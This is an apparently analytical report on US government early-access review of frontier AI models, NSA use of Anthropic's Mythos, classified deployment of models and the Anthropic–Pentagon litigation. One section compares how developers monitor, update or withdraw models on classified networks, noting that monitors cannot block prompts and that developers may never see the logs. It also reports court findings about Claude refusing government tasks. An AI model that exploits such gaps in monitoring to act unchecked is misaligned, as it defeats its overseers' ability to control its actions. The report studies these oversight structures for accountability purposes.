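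The director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the White House official who coordinates cyber policy), the President's science adviser, CISA and officials from the Department of War. The wording leaves unclear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. The Commerce Department, whose center tests models, helps design the test, but the NSA is not required to consult it about the result. Commerce nearly had no role, because a May draft left its Secretary out of the consultation, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

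A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", so a company could offer only a week. The May draft had allowed 90 days, BGR notes, and some industry officials wanted 14. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the signed text otherwise closely follows the draft Politico published on 22 May. Counting the access period back from a planned release creates the undisclosed-models loophole discussed above.

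Developers "collaborate" with the government to select trusted partners for early access. The order does not define "trusted partners" or restrict them to Americans. Under another section, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, which gives some idea of who might qualify.

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to forty banks and security firms on 1 October. In August it could ask the government whether the model is covered. Federal agencies could use the model from 1 September, and during that month the company and officials would agree which of the forty firms should have it next.

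The order grants partners access to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it gives no purpose for the government's own access. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and use, with the details left to the framework. These requirements might limit an agency to testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as directing agencies to assess how advanced models might serve defensive and offensive cyber operations. There is no public evidence that any agency has used a preview for an operation, though the order does not forbid it.

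The order also mentions no payment for the models and creates no duty to tell Congress about a preview.

### How voluntary the scheme is

A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule in the order. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models, so an official could not cite section 3 as authority for requiring a company to get permission before publishing a model.

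But the clause restricts only section 3. It does not limit export-control law, which Commerce used against Anthropic within two weeks. By mid-June every developer knew that officials could stop a model with 90 minutes' notice. A company invited to join a voluntary scheme would surely take that into account, but this is an inference from the sequence of events, not a documented threat.

A security firm left off a partner list might not know the list existed, and it could not sue under the order, which creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

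### What is classified, and what officials chose not to publish

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, the terms of participation or the partners' names. Officials finished the framework by the deadline. On 3 August an unnamed White House official indicated to Axios that it was unclassified but would not be made public, saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean that the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

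What outsiders know of its contents comes mostly from people briefed on White House meetings, whom Axios did not name. Protect Democracy summarises the reports:

- A covered model is a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. The framework does not clearly define "closed-source" or "advanced".
- Open models are excluded altogether.
- During the 30-day review, the developer's own employees face restrictions on using the model.
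- The model sits in a high-security environment, and someone logs access to it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

If these reports are right, the framework departs from the order. The order's test concerns cyber capabilities and does not distinguish between open and closed models, while the reported definition covers any threat to national security but excludes a whole class of models. The definition is also vague. TecnoAndroid observes that a narrow definition would let risky systems through, while a broad one would overwhelm agencies that have already lost staff to budget cuts.

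A developer's staff usually have access to its strongest models first. Under the reported restriction on employees, officials could for a few weeks have freer use of a new model than most of the people who built it. This might reduce the risk of theft or misuse by insiders, but it would also exclude many of the people best placed to notice if an agency used the model in an unusual way.

Logging would help with that, but the reports do not identify who keeps the logs or who may read them.

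### Gold Eagle

Section 2 of the order created another form of privileged knowledge by directing the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would find and confirm flaws, prevent conflicts between teams scanning the same systems, and decide which repairs should come first. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said the project had already begun to receive and rank flaws from many industries.

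A member of such a body may learn about a flaw in widely used software weeks before the public does. A bank could use that time to repair its systems. The NSA, which the Treasury must consult in forming the clearinghouse, could also exploit the flaw. The order directs Gold Eagle towards repairing flaws but does not address whether an agency may exploit one before it is repaired.

The White House named no participating companies, published no terms and cited no statute that authorises the programme. Protect Democracy links it to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats but, as the complaint points out, it does not authorise anyone to run a clearinghouse. A senior official acknowledged at the launch that without renewal of the act "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August, reporters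 at Cybersecurity Dive raised questions about how well the Treasury was overseeing the project and who would fund its central computer system.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved, and the framework's legal authority, and it asked the same questions about Gold Eagle. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) set a deadline of twenty working days. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director replied within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to treat the requests as urgent, and it cited limited resources.

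The group sued on 1 September and asked for the records by the end of the month. It argued that the records would soon be out of date, because the 2015 act was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it, and because new models were passing through the review every few weeks. It narrowed its request in a joint report to the court on 15 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as an agreement with the government, which then declined to produce the key documents.

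The cyber director's office refused the request on 30 October in a letter that answered for all four agencies. It withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) gives the same figures. The letter included a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Protect Democracy posted both documents. The fullest summary is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small website that reports on AI disputes.

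| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners were cleared for early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified. The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official who treated the framework as unclassified in August, though that official may have been imprecise, or the document may have been classified later. Parts of it might also describe the secret test, but then the law would normally require the agencies to black out those parts and release the rest. The letter says that no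 part of the 60 pages can reasonably be separated and released.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. The government relies on the 2015 information-sharing act, which also supports Gold Eagle. Congress wrote the act's secrecy clause for warnings about cyber threats, and defences against them, that companies share with the government. Rules for previewing AI models are not obviously either of these. Customer names might fit better if a company supplied them alongside such information.

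Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information, and the government has a plausible argument that it covers at least the names of the trusted partners. The government says these come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to the cyber director's office for national security purposes. A developer would not want a rival to see its customer list.

Exemption 5 protects internal government deliberation, communications with the President and legal advice. It fits the draft order well, since the index describes discussion of legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It fits the framework less well, because courts generally do not let agencies withhold a final policy as deliberation, and officials had told reporters that the framework was complete. The claim about communications with the President may be stronger,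 because that privilege can also cover final documents. But according to the complaint, the government has shared the framework with companies, which makes it harder to treat as an internal document.

The agencies also had to produce records of the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, but they cited only the May draft of the order. If that is all they have, the scheme may rest on the President's general powers, and no statute specifically provides for it. The group also requested Gold Eagle's terms of participation, but the index lists no record of them. Perhaps nobody wrote any down for the companies, or the search missed them.

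The government released nothing, but the index records that officials told AI labs which partners were "cleared". This is stronger evidence that the government was helping to decide who got access than a news report from unnamed sources would be. According to the explanation for exemption 4, the names originally came from the companies. It therefore appears that a developer submitted a list of customers, and officials reviewed it and sent back the approved names. The index does not show how many names officials rejected. If they approved every customer on every list, their control was mostly formal.

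The earliest of these messages was sent on 25 June, one day before CNBC's report about OpenAI and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore clearing partners before the rules for doing so were finished.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its summary on 6 November. The letter came from the office of the National Cyber Director, then Sean Cairncross. Boston 25 News' *The Latest* reports that the White House has since chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him.

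### Is the secrecy justified?

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This argument is persuasive for the test itself, since developers who knew its contents could train their models to pass it. There is also a case for withholding the partners' names. If a foreign intelligence service wanted to steal an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, knowing which forty companies had it would help the service target those with the weakest security.

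On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the President to publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), whose first signatory was Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), requests the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

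Five basic matters are still unpublished:

1. What a developer must do once it joins.
2. Which developers have joined.
3. How officials choose trusted partners, and on what grounds they refuse one.
4. Whether any foreign government is a partner.
5. What law authorises the scheme.

An attacker would probably gain little from learning the grounds for refusal or the legal basis. The government could publish both without naming any partners.

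The coalition also worries about competition. If only the largest companies have seen the rules, they can plan their releases around them and perhaps influence how officials apply them, while smaller laboratories have to guess what the rules are. The letter makes the same complaint on behalf of open-source developers, though the harm to them is less clear, because the reported framework exempts open models and so spares them a month's delay. They would instead be disadvantaged as users seeking early access. Protect Democracy argues that independent programmers seem to have no way to become trusted partners, although much of the world's software depends on code they maintain.

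The most serious charge is favouritism. Officials who can speed up one company's partners and hold back another's could reward friends with a valuable lead of a few weeks. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's page about the case, points to earlier conduct, including retaliation against AI companies that set limits on how the government could use their technology. That is a reason to publish the criteria. But nobody has produced an example of a partner that officials approved or refused for a political reason, and the 46 pages that might contain one are among those withheld.

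A declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026) quotes a Tech Policy Press article warning that a process built on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure" of AI governance. The group's memorandum says California's legislature faced end-of-session votes on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

### Who can check the scheme

A civilian testing body that published its results could supply some of the missing scrutiny. The Commerce Department's center used to do this, but it has become weaker and closer to the White House. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November, reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and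 Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Two former officials told AP anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress the center's findings. Others think that being closer to the President could bring it more influence and money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the request.

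In August, members of Congress asked why the center's reports had stopped, according to AP. They seem to have had little information about early access itself, since Protect Democracy says Congress has not seen the rules. The statutes on secret programmes may not help Congress, because a month of testing under a voluntary framework probably does not count as a significant intelligence activity.

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold some records from the public, including the plaintiffs, but bars them from using its exemptions to withhold information from Congress. A committee could therefore subpoena the seven-page framework and the partner lists, although the White House might still claim executive privilege. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, Boston 25 News reports. Jamie Raskin, who will chair the House Judiciary Committee, has already told agencies to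 preserve official messages sent on apps such as Signal, which can delete them automatically. His letters concern government records in general, but they matter here because any approval that officials gave by phone or in a disappearing message would not appear among the 28 emails and letters in the index.

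## The National Security Agency's use of Claude Mythos

The NSA decides which models the government's early-access scheme covers. The agency was reportedly using Mythos months before that scheme existed, although the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Almost everything the public knows about this comes from unnamed officials. Both the agency and Anthropic declined reporters' requests for comment on the arrangement.

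### What officials told reporters, April to June 2026

The first report came on 19 April, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, the earliest version of the model. Anthropic had given it to about 40 organisations but named only 12. One source said the NSA was among the unnamed organisations, and one said use had spread more widely within the Pentagon. It was unclear how the agency was using the model, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Reuters story, adds that NSA analysts tested Mythos in a secure, closed environment and found it impressive.

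The Pentagon had issued its designation in early March, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The NSA did not necessarily break the law by using Mythos in April. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that a judge had by then blocked the President's order that agencies stop using the company's products, along with one of the Pentagon's two designations. The other designation remained, with an order to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, supply to the NSA was exempt from the ban, but the article gives no details of the exemption.

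The authorisation may have come from the White House. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* reprints a New York Times report from late May, in which unnamed officials say that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model. A chief of staff has no legal authority of her own over an intelligence agency, so she was presumably conveying the President's decision or settling a dispute between departments. The report does not mention a written order.

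The officials said the reason was that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which was scarce on the classified networks. Mythos also ran better on that chip but could run on the previous generation. The NSA could therefore use Mythos on equipment it already had, while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Anthropic as a supplier.

The same officials said that Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract. The contract left out the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon had demanded, and would include a carve-out to keep the model away from Americans' data. The White House wanted other companies to sign similar contracts. How much the carve-out protects Americans depends on its wording, which is secret. The NSA targets foreigners, but the emails it intercepts may be to or from Americans. If the carve-out covers all such messages,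 analysts would have to filter them out before using the model. If it covers only deliberate searches for Americans, it may add little to existing law.

In early June the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the arrangement, reported that the agency was using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the engineers help staff use the model and customise it for specialised applications. The sources did not know whether the engineers assisted with live operations, and TechSpot notes that it was also unclear whether Mythos was part of any active campaign. One person said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, which describes a potential use. An agency can also do much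 offensive work, such as building an attack tool and testing it on a copy of a foreign system, without breaking into anything.

### How the agency partly lost the model

The June export controls on Mythos 5 also affected the NSA. In Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, one unnamed person said some analysts had received notice that they would lose Mythos, and another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The second claim fits a Bloomberg report, relayed in The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, that some of the roughly 200 organisations with Mythos Preview had kept it.

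A US official gave The Economist's defence editor a more specific explanation: the agency's red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, had lost the model because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. If so, the red teams depended on a company programme, and Anthropic could end their access. They could have carried on if the NSA had held the model's weights on its own servers. The Commerce Department's order was aimed at foreign nationals, but it also led to American intelligence staff losing a tool for testing their country's networks.

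Those tests are the best-supported use of Mythos at the agency, though the first public account exaggerated them. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said Warner had misunderstood. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an Associated Press account that also relies on one unnamed official. According to the official, intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their own classified systems and it found flaws within hours. No outsider had broken in, and the official did not say that Mythos had exploited the flaws in that time.

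Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 26 June reopening Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including government agencies. It is unclear whether the NSA's red teams were among them.

The agency has since sought more access. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports on the agency's role in the voluntary testing scheme and says the NSA's deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

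On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining supply chain risk designation against Anthropic, so the Pentagon may continue to remove the company's products. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a November analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic is contesting the ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior officials have asked the court to reconsider. They cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of what the government could lose by shutting the company out.

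Anthropic and the government still cooperate on some issues. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December Anthropic joined other technology companies in supporting the government's push for stronger encryption, which the NSA had urged other agencies to adopt. Public sources do not establish whether anyone signed the classified contract or which version of Mythos the NSA now uses.

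### The $9 billion request and the $800 million

The New York Times report focused mainly on funding. Current and former officials said the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy the chips that spy agencies needed for the latest models. Part of the money would pay for infrastructure, because Grace Blackwell chips need a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. Congress still had to approve the request. Meanwhile, the administration was reprogramming $800 million to get computing capacity sooner. A White House spokesman, Steven Cheung, attacked the leaks as selective and unverified, but his statement did not address either figure.

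Congress has the most control over the $9 billion. The intelligence committees authorise such spending, the appropriations committees provide the money, and both chambers vote on the resulting bills. Secret intelligence sums are normally listed in a classified schedule, so most members vote without having studied them. But the committees see the figures before the money is spent and can cut or refuse the request. They can also attach conditions, such as requiring agencies to log every query they send to a model.

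Officials can move the $800 million without a new vote because Congress has already approved it for another purpose. If the money is part of the intelligence budget, the intelligence and appropriations committees receive notice that officials want to move it.

The statute gives the committees no veto over such a move, but the Pentagon's financial rules tell officials to wait for the committees' approval before large transfers, and a department that ignored an objection could expect trouble with its next budget. If the $800 million came from Pentagon accounts, a few committee leaders probably had a chance to block it, but the rest of Congress would have had no say. Reprogramming also makes the $9 billion harder to refuse in the later vote, because the project would already be under way.

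Neither sum appears to pay for Mythos itself. Harris and Cho found only one Anthropic contract in the government's public spending database, a State Department award of $18,960. The database leaves out classified contracts, so the NSA's would not appear there. A legislator who studied the chip request could learn how much computing power the agencies wanted, but not which models they would run on it or for what purpose.

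The money would also take time to have an effect. Amazon Web Services runs most of the classified cloud in data centres that are physically separate from its commercial ones, and it cannot upgrade them quickly. The agencies could do some work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. Until the new data centres are ready, the agencies have a strong reason to keep using a model that runs on older chips.

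### How the legal label decides who hears of an operation

If an NSA analyst uses Mythos to find a flaw in the software that runs a foreign ministry's network, the rules on telling Congress depend on what the government does with the flaw and under whose authority.

If the agency uses the flaw to copy the ministry's email, that is intelligence gathering. The President does not have to sign a finding, but the intelligence committees must be told in advance if the activity is significant, and the agency is the first to judge whether it is. If the agency instead uses the flaw to disable the network, and the government intends to hide its role, the operation is normally a covert action and needs a finding, which the President may in some cases report only to the Gang of Eight.

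The armed forces could disable the same network without a finding. Under 10 U.S.C. 394, clandestine military operations in cyberspace count as traditional military activities, which the definition of covert action excludes. Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyberspace operations, would probably carry out the operation. It has long shared a base and a commanding general with the NSA, so an operation could move from one set of rules to the other while many of the same people worked on it with the same model.

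Congress has a separate notice rule for the riskier military operations. 10 U.S.C. 395 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". An operation qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The armed forces carry it out.
- It is meant to have an effect on a foreign country or terrorist group with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities.
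- The Pentagon rates at least one of several risks as medium or high. These include collateral effects, a gain or loss of intelligence, political retaliation and unintended detection.

The Secretary may treat an operation as sensitive even if the risk ratings are low. Covert actions are exempt because they have their own rule. Training exercises are also exempt if the affected countries have agreed to them.

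| What happens after Mythos finds the flaw | Legal label | Who hears of it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA copies the ministry's email | Intelligence activity | Intelligence committees | Beforehand, if the activity is significant |
| An intelligence agency secretly disables the network | Covert action | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Normally beforehand |
| The military disables it, at medium or high risk and outside open hostilities | Sensitive military cyber operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
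| The military disables it during open hostilities, or at low risk | Other military cyber operation | Defence committees | At a quarterly briefing, unless another rule applies |

Legislators cannot veto the operation in any of these cases. They may be able to object to an intelligence activity or a covert action in time, but notice of a military operation can come after the damage is done. As an exception to the last row, 10 U.S.C. 396 also requires notice to the defence committees within 48 hours if the military uses a cyber weapon that has passed a legal review. An attack program written by Mythos might count as such a weapon, though the model itself probably would not.

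Section 395 could apply differently to China and Iran, the two countries named in the Financial Times report. If the United States were openly fighting Iran, the section would not cover a military operation against an Iranian network, however risky, but it would cover the same operation against a Chinese network if the Pentagon rated one of the risks highly enough.

A better model could also mean that Congress is notified of fewer operations. Congress wrote the test in section 395 to catch operations likely to go wrong. If Mythos made an attack more precise and harder to detect, the Pentagon might rate every risk as low, and the operation would no longer require notice. There is no evidence that this has happened.

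None of these sections requires officials to mention that they used an AI model. A committee could receive full and timely notice of an operation without learning that Mythos was used in it.

No published evidence shows that the NSA has used Mythos unlawfully or failed to inform the committees. There is some evidence that it told them about at least the tests on its own networks. Warner, a member of the Gang of Eight, says the agency's director told him about the model's performance, but no public document shows whether he misunderstood what he heard.

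### The engineers as a check

The Anthropic engineers inside the NSA are unusual in that they may see how the agency uses the model while working for an outside company. Anthropic may have no other view of this work. A classified network has no connection to the public internet, so a developer cannot monitor its customers there in the usual way. In the court case over the designation, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the company's model for government users, after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The judges still thought the company could influence the model through training and updates, though sending updates does not give it a record of what users do.

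An engineer who adapts a model to a task needs examples of the task and of the model's mistakes. From these she might learn that the agency wants to find flaws in a particular make of router, but she would not need to know who owns the routers or what another team does with the flaws. The agency also decides which rooms she may enter and files she may open, and six people could follow only a small part of its work.

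Secrecy rules would limit what an Anthropic engineer could do with anything she learned. The terms for these engineers are not public, but people who work with classified information normally sign a non-disclosure agreement that binds them for life. Under 18 U.S.C. 798, anyone who discloses classified information about communications intelligence without authority can go to prison for up to ten years. If an engineer saw an analyst run Mythos on Americans' messages in breach of the contract, she might not be allowed to tell her chief executive, who would need a clearance and the government's agreement that he needed to know. Anthropic could therefore have no way of learning that the agency had broken the contract.

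She would have a lawful route inside the government. An employee of an intelligence contractor can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, she can approach the committees herself, provided she gives notice and follows instructions for doing so securely. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a breach of the law or a serious problem in how an agency runs a secret activity, but not a disagreement about policy. Use on Americans' data might well qualify, but a lawful attack that Anthropic would never have agreed to support probably would not.

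The engineers also have reasons to stay quiet. Their job is to make Mythos more useful to the agency, and their employer wants to keep the contract while it fights the Pentagon in court. An auditor would have a right to read the logs and a duty to report what was in them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the engineers have that right or that duty.

The engineers could still be valuable witnesses. The intelligence committees could question them in closed session without waiting for one to complain, because Section 798 does not stop anyone from giving information to a congressional committee that lawfully demands it.

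## Frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks

The NSA's arrangement for Mythos is separate from the contracts that supply frontier models to the rest of the Pentagon. Those contracts are better documented because a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over one clause reached the courts, where both sides had to describe how the company's models work inside military systems.

### How a model reaches a classified network

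Because a classified network has no internet connection, someone has to install a complete copy of the model inside it.

One way frontier models reach classified networks is through a cloud company's secret region, a set of separate data centres for secret work. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, through Anthropic's partner platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the process, based on evidence the government did not dispute. Anthropic trains a model and hands it over. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, then approve it for use. After that, the installed copy does not change. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It can only offer a full replacement, which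 has to pass the tests again.

Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an analyst asked Claude Gov to build profiles of American protesters, the monitor might record a high score, but only the government or its contractors could see it. Anthropic's usage policy binds the Pentagon by contract, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

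OpenAI claims much more control over its own cloud service. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company runs a "safety stack" that includes classifiers (programs that detect forbidden uses), which it can update. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work on the project. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. It does not explain who reads the classifiers' results, or how a warning would get from a classified network to anyone who could act on it.

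The other route is to carry the weights in on a storage device. This is reportedly how OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in 2025. The last column below is inferred from how an offline computer works, and a contract could give the developer further rights.

| | Claude Gov on a partner's cloud | OpenAI's cloud service, by its own account | Weights carried in |
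|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps logs | The government or its contractors | OpenAI has not said | The site that runs the computer |
| Who can update the model | Anthropic offers a replacement; the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it | OpenAI can update the classifiers; it has not said who approves a new model | The site, if the developer supplies a new copy |
| Who can withdraw it | The government or its contractors | Either side can end the contract; OpenAI has not said whether it can cut off the service | The site |
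| What the developer sees | Feedback that the government chooses to give | Enough to check its limits, it says | Whatever the site chooses to show it |

### The quarrel over two exceptions

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's usage policy for the military eventually permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

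That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

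Anthropic and the Pentagon came close to a deal. On the last afternoon they disagreed only about "a few words" on lawful surveillance, according to a New York Times report cited in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. According to The Atlantic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans, such as their locations and card payments. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's wording would have stopped Pentagon staff from searching LinkedIn.

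On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. These threats conflict, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

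The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and his department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain whether a vital system will work. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, though an officer under attack could hardly wait for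 an answer.

This is a good argument against giving a company a say in individual operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a say beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had publicly accepted that the department makes military decisions. The argument is weaker as a defence of "any lawful use", because elected government includes Congress, and Congress has written few rules for these uses of AI. Amodei said that setting the limits is Congress's job in the long run.

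### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, so the company had to bring two cases. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one designation while it considered the case. In reasoning quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

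Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

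The government's only justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth announced it. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In court, the government made only the weaker claim that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude.

Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to notify congressional committees. Hegseth sent them letters that did not describe what milder measures he had considered, and Lin counted this omission among the procedural errors. The Pentagon must therefore notify Congress when it excludes a supplier under this law, but installing a new model on a classified network does not by itself trigger any of the notice rules described earlier.

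On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under 41 U.S.C. 4713. That law has broader wording, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas noted that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing work for government users, and reasoned that a defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. In the California case, the refusals that the government kept citing had occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

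Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress intended the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being labelled security threats.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it cannot stop them from doing other business with Anthropic.

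The two courts' accounts of Anthropic's power are compatible. The company loses control of Claude once the Pentagon installs it, but decides beforehand what to train it to refuse. Trained refusals are among the few limits that can work on a classified network without anyone outside reading the logs. Under the appeals court's ruling, a company that trains its model to refuse something against the Pentagon's wishes risks exclusion.

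### What OpenAI's clauses add

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, a few hours after the ban. The next day it published the main clauses and said the agreement ruled out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. On 2 March it added more wording on surveillance. Most of the clauses restate rules that already bind the Pentagon.

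| Subject | What the published text provides | Does it add a limit? |
|---|---|---|
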